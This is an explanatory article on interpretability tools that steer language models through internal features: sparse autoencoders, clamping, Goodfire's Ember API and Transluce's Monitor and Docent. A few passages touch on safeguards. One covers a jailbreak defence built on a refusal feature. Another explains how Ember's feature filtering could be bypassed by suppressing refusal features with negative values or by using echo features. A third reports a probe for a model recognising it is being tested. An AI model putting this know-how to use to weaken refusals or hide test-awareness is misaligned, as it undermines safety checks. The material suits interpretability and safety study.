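# Commercial interpretability platforms and APIs for controlling AI models through their internal features

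## What does it mean to control a model through its features?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Since 2024 a few organisations have turned some of its methods into tools that outsiders can use. Goodfire, a company, ran a hosted service called Ember from December 2024 to February 2026, and Transluce, a nonprofit, offers a tool called Monitor. These tools let a person see which concepts are active inside a language model as it processes a text, then strengthen or weaken a concept and watch the output change. A concept, in the form the software handles, is usually called a *feature*.

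A developer who wants a less flattering chatbot normally has to write an instruction, which the model may not follow, or retrain the model. Feature control is meant to let the developer turn down the flattery directly.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Any number the network computes is an *activation*. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which are the parameters learned in training, stay the same.

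Layers only add to the residual stream, so its state halfway through the model contains the summed output of every earlier layer, and every later layer reads from it. This makes it a good place to observe the model's computation and intervene in it.

Layers also have hidden units called *neurons*, which researchers can study one at a time by seeing what makes each one fire. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined a tiny transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so someone who turned it up to get more citations might get Korean instead. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For years, most researchers considered single neurons too mixed in meaning to be of much use, though others disputed this in 2026.

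The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as its own combination of neurons, or equivalently a direction in the space of activations. This can work because any one text involves only a few concepts, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

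Bricken and colleagues also found that a model can reach a lower loss when a neuron responds to several inputs, even without this pressure. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly but must guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the neuron towards responding to two inputs.

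### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on recorded activations while leaving the language model itself frozen. Call the residual stream for one token at one layer *x*. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

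$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$, is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds the results and a fixed offset. People call the full set of features a *sparse dictionary*.

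On its own this would be a pointless exercise, since a longer list can simply copy a shorter one. The training loss rules that out by charging for every active feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second pushes most entries of *f* to zero, and the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering this penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) describes two common alternatives to the penalty. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

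That loss does not reward features for being meaningful to people. Researchers hope that the sparse description of a model's activations that minimizes it will also be one that people can read, and the evidence for this comes from inspecting the results. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder had not merely rediscovered the neurons.

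The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so only about 12 million did.

### Where the labels come from

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model write a short description of what those texts share. Users of commercial tools search and read these descriptions, called *feature labels*.

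Templeton and colleagues checked how well feature descriptions fit by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations for each of four features, chosen because their meaning looked straightforward. The scale ran from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly fits). Strong activations scored well, but the descriptions fit weak ones less closely. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A feature's label can fit the texts that activate it even if the feature fails to fire on many other texts containing the same concept.

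A bigger problem for control is that a label describes what activates a feature, which need not match what happens when someone turns the feature up. For this reason, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) avoided labels in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. To find features that make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests, they asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then turned up each feature in turn on 250 test prompts. Most of the 52 barely changed the refusal rate or lowered it a little, but one raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%. All 52 had been active during a refusal, and their activations alone could not have identified that one with certainty.

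### Steering and clamping

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest version adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \lambda d$$

*Clamping* instead fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value *c*. In the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, the software splits *x* into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, replaces the feature's activation with *c* in the reconstruction, adds the error back untouched, and hands the result to the next layer. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

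$$x' = x + (c - f)\,d$$

where *f* is what the feature read before the edit. So clamping is addition, with the amount worked out afresh at every token.

An example with three numbers in place of several thousand makes this concrete. Let *x* = (2, 1, 0) and let the feature's direction be *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Suppose that the encoder reads along the same direction (real encoders need not) with a bias of −1. The feature then reads

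ReLU(0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 − 1) = 1.0.

Clamping the feature to 0 switches it off by subtracting 1.0 × *d*, which gives (1.4, 0.2, 0). Clamping it to 4 turns it up by adding 3*d*, which gives (3.8, 3.4, 0). The first two numbers both change each time because the feature is represented by a combination of them.

On a later token where the feature's activation is 0, the same clamp adds 4*d*, while plain addition with λ = 3 still adds 3*d*. To test whether a feature matters, Wong and colleagues remove it by subtracting all of *x*'s component along *d*, here 2.0 × *d*, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). This removes more than clamping to 0 does, because the bias of −1 means the feature's activation measures only the part of that component above 1.

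Choosing the strength takes trial and error. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of a feature's highest activation on their dataset, and they usually had to exceed that maximum to get interesting results. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function adds its inputs. At a hundred times the maximum, a model's output typically becomes incoherent and may repeat one token forever. The useful range varies from feature to feature, and whether the result is better than what a well-written prompt would produce is a separate question.

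### Reading is not editing

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as personal data or cheating. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. The model's activations over many texts about cats average something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and this average serves as the cat direction. If the activations from a new text point the same way, that suggests the text is about cats. Probes used in practice usually learn from examples both with and without the property, and they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

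That is nearly the same arithmetic as the encoder's. A probe with the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a threshold of 1 would flag the vector (2, 1, 0) from the example above, and the vector would pass to the next layer unchanged. A probe that misfires raises a false alarm, whereas a misjudged edit changes the text that the user sees.

Probes and dictionaries also differ in how much work they take to set up. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary only has to be trained once, after which one or a few prompts are typically enough to find a feature, while a conventional probe needs its own dataset for every concept. A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. When the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have forgotten it, which is impossible for a transformer. They noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before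 the answer. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation made the model produce the word and explain that it cannot forget.

Templeton and colleagues also compared feature steering with steering directions built from the one or two examples that had been enough to find each feature. Those directions steered about as well as the feature in two cases out of seven and failed in the other five. The comparison favours features because it included only cases where feature steering had already worked. Templeton and colleagues expect the advantage of features to shrink or vanish with more examples.

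Reading establishes a correlation, and it takes an edit to show that the model uses what the feature tracks. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and stayed silent on the same typo in English prose. That looks like a detector for bugs, but a detector could sit in the network without affecting anything. So Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, and the model wrote an error message for an error that was not there. At minus five times the maximum, on code that did contain the bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without it. (The encoder never outputs negative values, but nothing stops a user from setting one.)

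Researchers often combine reading a model's internal features with changing them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a probe for signs that its Claude Mythos Preview model recognised when it was being tested, and the probe detected them 8 to 17% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed the concept to see how the model behaved without it.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and access to the weights

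Older ways of changing a model's behaviour act on other parts of the system. A prompt changes the input, while fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) changes the weights.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | A text box |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, for every later input | The weights, or a training service from the developer |
| Steering | The activations at a chosen layer, while the model runs | Reading and writing activations |
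| Probing | Nothing | Reading activations |

O'Brien and colleagues call prompting "black-box steering" because it works on a model whose internals are hidden. Feature steering requires no retraining, and a user can turn it off for the next request by setting λ to zero. But it requires access to the model's intermediate computations, and the usual commercial interface only accepts and returns text.

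Anyone who holds a model's weights can intervene on it in this way. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can do the same. With a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access can. Claude 3 Sonnet is the standard example. Anthropic kept the model proprietary, for safety and competitive reasons, and did not publish even its size. In May 2024 it announced in *Golden Gate Claude* that it could tune the bridge feature up or down, and for a short time it served the edited model to the public. Users could talk to this model, but Anthropic had chosen which feature to change. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post of the same name, asked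 it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

Anyone who downloads an open model still needs GPUs, the specialised processors that run neural networks, and has to train a dictionary. O'Brien and colleagues took about a week to train one with 24,576 features for a small model on a single Nvidia A100. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that training their dictionaries took orders of magnitude less computing than training the models had. But Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing than training the model did. The two estimates are compatible because a useful dictionary takes far less computing than a complete one, which nobody has yet produced.

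After the autoencoder is trained, each of its potentially millions of features needs a description, and the descriptions need to be searchable. The Anthropic team also had to build a server for the autoencoder, an interface for steering, and displays of which features fire on a given prompt. Some of this is already available for open models. Wong and colleagues worked with Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 because public dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, already covered all their layers.

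With a *hosted API*, the provider runs the model and the dictionary on its own machines, keeps the labels in a searchable index, and lets customers read or set features over the internet without owning a GPU. Like an individual researcher, the provider needs the model's weights, so it either hosts open-weight models, as Goodfire did with Ember, or makes an agreement with the developer of a closed model.

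## How did Goodfire's Ember API work?

Goodfire built its tools on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In 2024 it released a public preview in September, a beta programming toolkit in November, and Ember on 23 December. The preview ran on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Ember offered Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

### The September 2024 preview

The preview was a chat interface with a sparse autoencoder attached to layer 19 of a Llama model. It listed features that had shaped Llama's reply, and users could turn them up or down to see how the reply changed. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the interface chose which features to list.

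A feature can be active without affecting the reply, as O'Brien and colleagues found with most of their 52 candidate refusal features. Goodfire therefore ranked features by their estimated influence on the reply. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software subtracted the average logit of all tokens from the logit of the token the model chose, then calculated how much this difference would change if each feature were slightly stronger. It repeated the calculation for every position in the text so far, added up the results for each feature, and listed the features with the largest totals. Subtracting the average kept out features that raise the scores of many or all tokens.

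The user could then set a feature to any value between $-h_{max}$ and $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ is the feature's highest activation on the texts Goodfire used for labelling. Ember followed the clamping procedure of Templeton and colleagues, which leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error unchanged.

Goodfire reported that some features were easy to steer, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It conjectured that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so layers after the nineteenth add the rest of the concept once the edit is made.

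It also found "echo" features, which fire on similar inputs. The training loss doesn't discourage them, because two features at strength ½ incur the same sparsity penalty as one at strength 1. Turning up one echo in a group usually worked, but suppressing a behaviour often meant setting several to negative values, perhaps because later parts of the network restore the removed signal.

### A developer's session

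Ember let programs do what the preview's users had done by hand. This sketch follows the calls in Goodfire's *Quickstart* and its reference pages:

```python
import goodfire
from openai import OpenAI

client = goodfire.Client(api_key=KEY)
variant = goodfire.Variant("meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct")
question = [{"role": "user", "content": "How do vaccines work?"}]

# Search the labels and take the best match
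formal = client.features.search("formal writing style", model=variant, top_k=1)[0]

# List the features most active on a text
for hit in client.features.inspect(question, model=variant).top(k=5):
    print(hit.feature.label, hit.activation)

# Turn the feature up, then save the edit as text
variant.set(formal, 0.5)
saved = variant.json()

# Ask the edited model through OpenAI's own client library
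oai = OpenAI(api_key=KEY, base_url=GOODFIRE_URL)
reply = oai.chat.completions.create(
    extra_body={"controller": variant.controller.json()},
    model=variant.base_model,
    messages=question,
)
print(reply.choices[0].message.content)
```

The developer started by getting an API key from Goodfire's website and creating a *variant*, which was a base model plus a list of edits. The list was empty at first.

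The search function compares the developer's phrase with the feature labels and returns the closest matches. In a notebook Goodfire published for the November beta, a search for pirate features on Llama 3 8B returned features including "Pirate-related language and themes", "The model should roleplay as a pirate" and one for mentions of rum. Goodfire advised trying several features.

Search depended on the quality of the feature labels. Goodfire had Claude write them from texts that activated each feature to varying degrees, then checked them with a fairly strict test, in which a language model was given a label and had to pick which of four texts belonged to the feature. But Goodfire reported that its pipeline struggled with many of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or on the special tokens that separate turns in a chat, and Claude tended to label them as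 being about those tokens, missing what they store about the conversation. A developer searching for a behaviour would have trouble finding such a feature.

**Searching by contrast.** The developer can instead supply example conversations with and without the wanted behaviour, as few as one of each, and get back the features that distinguish them. Goodfire found that a simple version of this search also returned many spurious features, so it added a step that reorders the results by how well their labels fit a short description of the goal.

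The beta notebook contrasted an ordinary offer of help with a joke about an alligator in a vest. The top result was a feature for the model telling a joke, as intended. But the joke was in a user message, and the five results also included "The user's turn to speak in a conversation" and a feature for users posing riddles. Contrasting two sets of examples picks up any difference between them, including accidental ones.

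The `inspect` function lists the features that are active in a conversation. According to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, it ranks them by default by the number of tokens on which they are active, but it can also use the mean, maximum or sum of their activations. When Goodfire inspected a short exchange about whales in the beta notebook, "Whales and their characteristics" scored about 2.5, but "Animal-related concepts and discussions" scored zero, even though whales are animals. So a zero score doesn't show that a concept is absent from the text.

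The beta offered two modes for setting a feature's value. Pinning, also known as clamping, holds a feature at a fixed activation. Nudging, the default, adds a set amount to the activation according to Goodfire's introductory notebook. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* instead describes it as amplifying the feature where it is already present, which would do nothing on a text where the feature is inactive. The published examples fit addition better. With a pirate feature nudged to 0.6, the model answered "Hello. How are you?" with "Ahoy matey!", and a plain greeting is unlikely to have activated that feature.

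The later reference lists only a feature and a value for `variant.set`. Goodfire says the value is typically between −1 and 1, though it also tried 1.4. The entry doesn't define the unit, but if Goodfire kept the preview's convention, a value of 1 means the feature's highest recorded activation. `inspect` uses a different scale, on which a feature for the Spanish greeting "Hola" reached 3.9 on a single token.

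Goodfire promoted this scale as an advantage over prompts. In Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, chief executive Eric Ho argued that a prompt often forces a choice between concise and not concise, whereas a feature can take any strength in between. He showed the mean length of replies at several strengths of a conciseness feature. *Goodfire*, Mehta's 2025 profile for the investment firm Contrary, gave "70% friendly, 50% concise, and 80% professional" as a possible specification. But the number sets the size of the edit, and the behaviour need not change in proportion. In Goodfire's own test of pirate speech on the 70B model, the style shifted fully at around 0.5.

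Ho also named a limit. Steering draws on what the model already knows, so a developer who wants to add new knowledge should fine-tune.

The beta notebook also includes a steered answer with a factual error. With the joke feature set to 0.5, Llama 3 8B opened its answer about the moon with a joke, as intended, but then gave the moon's distance as about 2,000 miles. The actual distance is about 239,000 miles, and 2,000 is closer to the moon's diameter. An unsteered model of this size might make the same mistake, and Goodfire did not show the unsteered answer for comparison.

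**Saving and calling the variant.** A saved variant was a short piece of JSON text that recorded which features to edit and by how much. In the beta, Goodfire could also store named variants on its servers for everyone in the customer's organisation to use. Developers could call a variant by pointing OpenAI's client library at Goodfire's server. The request named the unmodified base model and carried the edits in an extra field called `controller`. A company that had built its product on OpenAI's interface could therefore try steering by changing a few lines of code. LangChain also had a wrapper, *ChatGoodfire*, for developers who built applications with its framework.

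### AutoSteer

AutoSteer let users describe the behavior they wanted in a single phrase, such as "be funny", and then found the features and chose their strengths. In the Ember announcement, Goodfire presented it as a way to find the right features and strengths, which is difficult in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

AutoSteer automates contrastive search. According to *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an outside evaluation, it writes examples that do and do not show the wanted behaviour, then uses Goodfire's dictionary to identify the features that distinguish them. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, another outside evaluation, gives nearly the same description and adds that AutoSteer optimises a value for each feature and returns a short list of features and values, which the developer can apply to a variant.

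The developer can still read the labels on the resulting list and remove an edit that looks wrong. But the result depends on how well the generated examples represent what the developer meant, and a phrase like "be professional" can mean many things.

### Conditions and classifiers

Ember's `set_when` function lets a developer apply an edit only in some conversations. It reads one feature and edits another when the first passes a threshold. In the beta notebook, Goodfire turned up a pirate feature whenever a whale feature exceeded 0.1. The model then described squids in ordinary English and whales in pirate English.

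Goodfire's more serious example was a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it normally refuses. When Ember detected the pattern of a jailbreak, it would turn up a refusal feature. Goodfire said in its announcement that this made the model drastically more robust with no effect on performance, latency or cost. It based the claim on its own test with prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests.

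Another function, `abort_when`, stopped the model mid-reply when a feature got too strong and let the developer's program decide what to do next. Mehta describes an example from Goodfire's documentation in which the program watches a feature for references to Coca-Cola. When the feature passes its threshold, generation stops, the program adds information about a brand partnership to the prompt, and the model continues from where it left off. The program therefore looks up the information only when it is relevant. The AutoConditional function wrote the condition from a description for developers who did not know which features to watch.

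Developers could also use feature activations without steering the model. The `activations` function returned a table with a row for every token and a column for every feature. Nearly all of the entries were zero. For a text of 200 tokens and a dictionary of 65,000 features, with about 91 active per token, the table would have 13 million entries, of which around 18,000 would be above zero. A developer could train an ordinary classifier on this table, using the features as ready-made inputs to a probe.

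Goodfire demonstrated this on financial news by training a decision tree, a classifier that asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The tree used only three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and Goodfire reported 75% accuracy at judging sentiment. A person can read the whole classifier in a few seconds, which would be hard with a fine-tuned model. Goodfire also wrote that classifiers like this may be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning. But the announcement has no accuracy figure for either alternative on the same task, so it is hard to tell whether 75% is good.

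### How Goodfire designed the dictionaries

Ember relied on one dictionary of features for each model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* places them at layer 19 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 50 of 80 in the 70B model, about three-fifths of the way through each. On average, 91 features were active per token in the 8B model and 121 in the 70B model.

Goodfire trained the preview's dictionary on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations between people and language models. It had also tried ordinary web text, which produced interesting features that worked less well in a chat application. Goodfire explained that many of the features that control behaviour, such as the style of a reply, fire on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Web text does not contain those tokens, so a dictionary trained on it does not learn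 those features.

Training on a mix of chat and other text gave more varied features, but many more of them were dead, meaning they never fired. Goodfire also had the impression that the live features were much less suitable for steering, even when their meaning was clear. It conjectured that features become readable earlier in training than they become steerable, and that a varied dataset of the same size has too few examples of each feature to make it steerable. If so, good labels are weak evidence that a set of features will steer well.

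Measuring the quality of a dictionary turned out to be difficult. Many researchers expect dictionaries with fewer active features per token to be easier to interpret. McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, the original text of the preview post, reported that Goodfire had not found this to be particularly accurate, at least below 100 active features. The count also includes features that are barely active and contribute almost nothing. McGrath, who is Goodfire's chief scientist, described a second measure, called fidelity:

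$$\mathrm{fidelity}(x) = \frac{l_{SAE}(x) - l(x)}{l_{ablated}(x) - l(x)}$$

Here $l(x)$ is the model's normal prediction loss on a text, $l_{SAE}(x)$ is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $l_{ablated}(x)$ is the loss when zeros replace them. A value of 0 means that the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 1 means that it is no better than zeros. The measure is compute-intensive because it requires three runs of the model for every text, and it is noisy because some texts are harder to predict than others.

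McGrath found it useful to look at how often features fire. In a good dictionary, firing frequencies cluster around once per thousand tokens. Features that fired very rarely were often dead or performed badly when steered.

Goodfire also tested steering for Ember by turning up features for behaviours such as pirate speech, melancholy and anxiety on a range of prompts and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the replies from 0 to 10. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published on the day of Ember's launch, reports a conflict between the product's two uses, steering and classification. In Goodfire's experience, steering works better with dictionaries from around the middle of the model that have fewer features in total, and fewer active at once, than researchers usually train. Goodfire expected classification to work better with broader dictionaries from early or late layers,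 depending on the task.

Goodfire did not explain the difference, but the preview's findings about echo features suggest a reason. A broad dictionary can split a concept into many narrow features. This helps a classifier, which can weigh dozens of them at once, but makes it harder to change a behaviour by editing one or two. Goodfire hoped that newer kinds of dictionary, such as crosscoders, which learn features from several layers together, would resolve this conflict. In the meantime, Ember's customers used the same dictionary to classify text and steer models.

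### Which features Goodfire removed

The dictionaries learned some harmful features from real conversations, and most of those Goodfire found related to graphic descriptions of criminal content. Goodfire removed harmful and dead features, which together made up about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one. It did not publish a breakdown, so these figures are upper limits on the share it judged harmful. Since the two dictionaries came from similar chat data, dead features probably account for most of the difference between them.

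In a statement on safety, Goodfire said it removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. It also monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features by email, and Goodfire said it evaluated each request.

This filtering stopped a customer from looking up a removed feature and turning it up through the API, which is probably enough to deter casual misuse. It did much less against a determined user, for several reasons:

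- Features overlap. If Goodfire removed one feature for a harmful theme, an echo with a vaguer label could remain, and turning up a single echo usually works.
- Some features are useful in both directions. The jailbreak defence needed a refusal feature that customers could turn up, and `variant.set` also accepts negative values. Suppressing refusals may take several features, but the feature filter does not prevent it. That leaves the checks on inputs and outputs.
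- The weights of Llama are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can skip Ember and its filters.

Goodfire mainly argued that dictionaries for the leading open models of 2024 did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. This judgement applied to those particular models, and Goodfire committed to developing safety evaluations as its work scaled up.

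Removing these features also hindered safety work. A company that wants to detect graphic criminal content in its chatbot's replies needs a feature that fires on such content, but Goodfire removed those features. It could have let users read them and blocked only edits, but the published descriptions don't mention this distinction.

### Prices, limits and later growth

During the closed beta, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* listed $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, counting both input and output. Goodfire charged only for input tokens when users collected features from a text. By August 2025, Mehta reports, the prices had roughly doubled to $0.35 and $1.90.

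Mehta reports that each organisation could process 50,000 tokens per minute across all functions. It could make 1,000 search requests per minute but only 30 AutoSteer requests, which Mehta takes as a sign that AutoSteer needed far more computing. An organisation using the 70B model at the token limit all day would process 72 million tokens and pay about $137, or roughly $50,000 over a year. Unless Goodfire raised the limit for large customers, Ember could not have earned much from any one of them.

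Goodfire has not published a total for Ember's traffic. Mehta wrote that the number of tokens was nearly tripling every month and that hundreds of researchers were using the service, but he gave no starting figure, so the growth rate is of little use for estimating the scale.

In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement describing Ember as a general-purpose platform for interpreting many kinds of AI model, with the Llama API as an early application. A month later it released Paint with Ember, which applied the same technique to the image generator SDXL-Turbo. According to Mehta, the tool divided the model's internal representation of a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and offered 10,240 features. A user could paint a feature onto chosen patches to make the corresponding concept appear in that part of the image.

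## What do Transluce and other providers offer?

In October 2024, two months before Goodfire launched Ember, the nonprofit Transluce released Monitor, another tool for inspecting and steering a Llama model. Monitor works on the model's existing neurons, so Transluce had to work out what each neuron responds to but did not have to train a sparse autoencoder.

### A description for every neuron

Monitor examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336). *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce described all of them.

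Llama computes a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

Here *z* is the residual stream as the neuron receives it, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can activate strongly in either the positive or the negative direction. One neuron had its highest activations on texts such as a question about ski routes in the eastern Sierra, and its lowest on texts about Portland and Puget Sound. Transluce therefore described both directions of every neuron, for a total of about 917,000 descriptions.

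Transluce based the descriptions on the texts that activate each neuron most, much as others do for feature labels. It found these texts by running Llama on ten billion tokens of web text and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Goodfire also used. It then showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 10 to 20 of these texts per neuron, with the most activating tokens marked.

A single description of a neuron is often poor, so Transluce generated many and kept the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five descriptions included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Variety among the descriptions mattered a lot. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step made the results worse, and Choi and colleagues suspect this was because the descriptions became more alike.

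To score a description, another model, called a simulator, reads it along with a new text and guesses on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. For example, if a neuron's activations on four tokens are 1, 0, 6 and 9, the simulator might guess 0, 2, 8 and 10 from a good description, a correlation of 0.96. It might guess 5, 6, 5 and 6 from a vague one, a correlation of 0.14. Each test includes 20 texts that activate the neuron strongly and 5 random ones, so an overly broad description loses points on the random texts.

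Transluce fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions for 2,000 neurons, then used the fine-tuned model to write 25 candidate descriptions for each direction of every neuron. Writing and scoring them cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

Transluce says that its automated descriptions match the quality of a human expert's. On 100 random neurons, they scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the paper's authors and tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the software tried 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the automated ones, so the team repeated the test with a larger Llama model without that training. The automated descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 against 0.34, but the drop in both scores shows how much the absolute score depends on the simulator. Even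 a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in a neuron's activations unexplained.

### Which neurons matter for an answer

In Monitor, a user chats with Llama and looks at the neurons behind part of the conversation. Monitor can rank these neurons by *activation* or by *attribution*, which is their estimated influence on a particular output token. Goodfire's preview also used attribution.

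The two rankings can differ a lot. Suppose Llama is writing a recipe in French and the next word is "beurre" (butter). A neuron for French text might have an activation of 9, with each unit adding only 0.01 to the score of "beurre". A neuron for dairy products might have an activation of 2, with each unit adding 0.8. The French neuron ranks far higher by activation. But multiplying each activation by its effect per unit, a common way to estimate attribution, gives 1.6 for the dairy neuron and 0.09 for the French one.

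So attribution is the better guide to why the model gave an answer. But Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution can have activations well below their strongest ones, and the descriptions may not cover those weaker activations. The descriptions of the neurons that attribution ranks highest can therefore be less reliable.

Either ranking can produce a long list, so Monitor includes an AI assistant, the "AI linter", that groups the neurons relevant to a user's question by theme. Choi and colleagues say it sometimes fails to find informative groups and suggest letting users guide it.

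To steer a model with Monitor, the user describes a concept in ordinary language. The software searches its neuron descriptions for matches, which can be in any of the 32 layers, and strengthens or suppresses those neurons together. The arithmetic is the same as for clamping a feature, since each neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction. The main difference is that Ember edited learned features at a single layer, while Monitor may need to edit a group of neurons to affect one concept.

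### Why 9.8 looks smaller than 9.11

In Transluce's best-known example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, a mistake many language models have made. Transluce co-founder Jacob Steinhardt presented the example in a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*.

With Monitor, Transluce traced Llama's mistake of ranking 9.8 below 9.11 to neurons that respond to dates. As a date, 9/8 comes before 9/11. Llama answered correctly when the team suppressed these neurons, according to a summary by Huang, Choi and colleagues in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). Choi and colleagues also mention that Monitor revealed "bible" neurons firing on texts unrelated to the Bible. Verse numbers would push the model towards the same error, since verse 9:8 comes before 9:11.

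Suppressing the neurons changed the answer, which is causal evidence for this explanation. To work as a permanent fix, the edit would have to apply only to questions about decimals, because Llama still needs to treat the numbers as dates when a user asks which of two events happened first. Monitor is more useful here for diagnosing the problem than for repairing it.

Transluce chose neurons partly to avoid the cost of training sparse autoencoders. Choi and colleagues argue that neurons can also show where a model's errors come from. For example, a model may be confused because one neuron responds to both dates and decimals, and an autoencoder, which is supposed to separate the two concepts, could hide that. However, suppressing such a neuron affects everything it does.

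### Docent reads transcripts

Transluce's next major tool, Docent, analyses the transcripts of AI agents and does not look inside the model. Meng, Huang and colleagues introduced it in March 2025 in *Introducing Docent*. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Transluce explains that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is too much for a person to read, let alone a thousand such transcripts.

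Docent combines database queries with an LLM judge, a language model that reads and grades text. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A language model reads each one separately and summarises the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two.
3. A second query collects the summaries.
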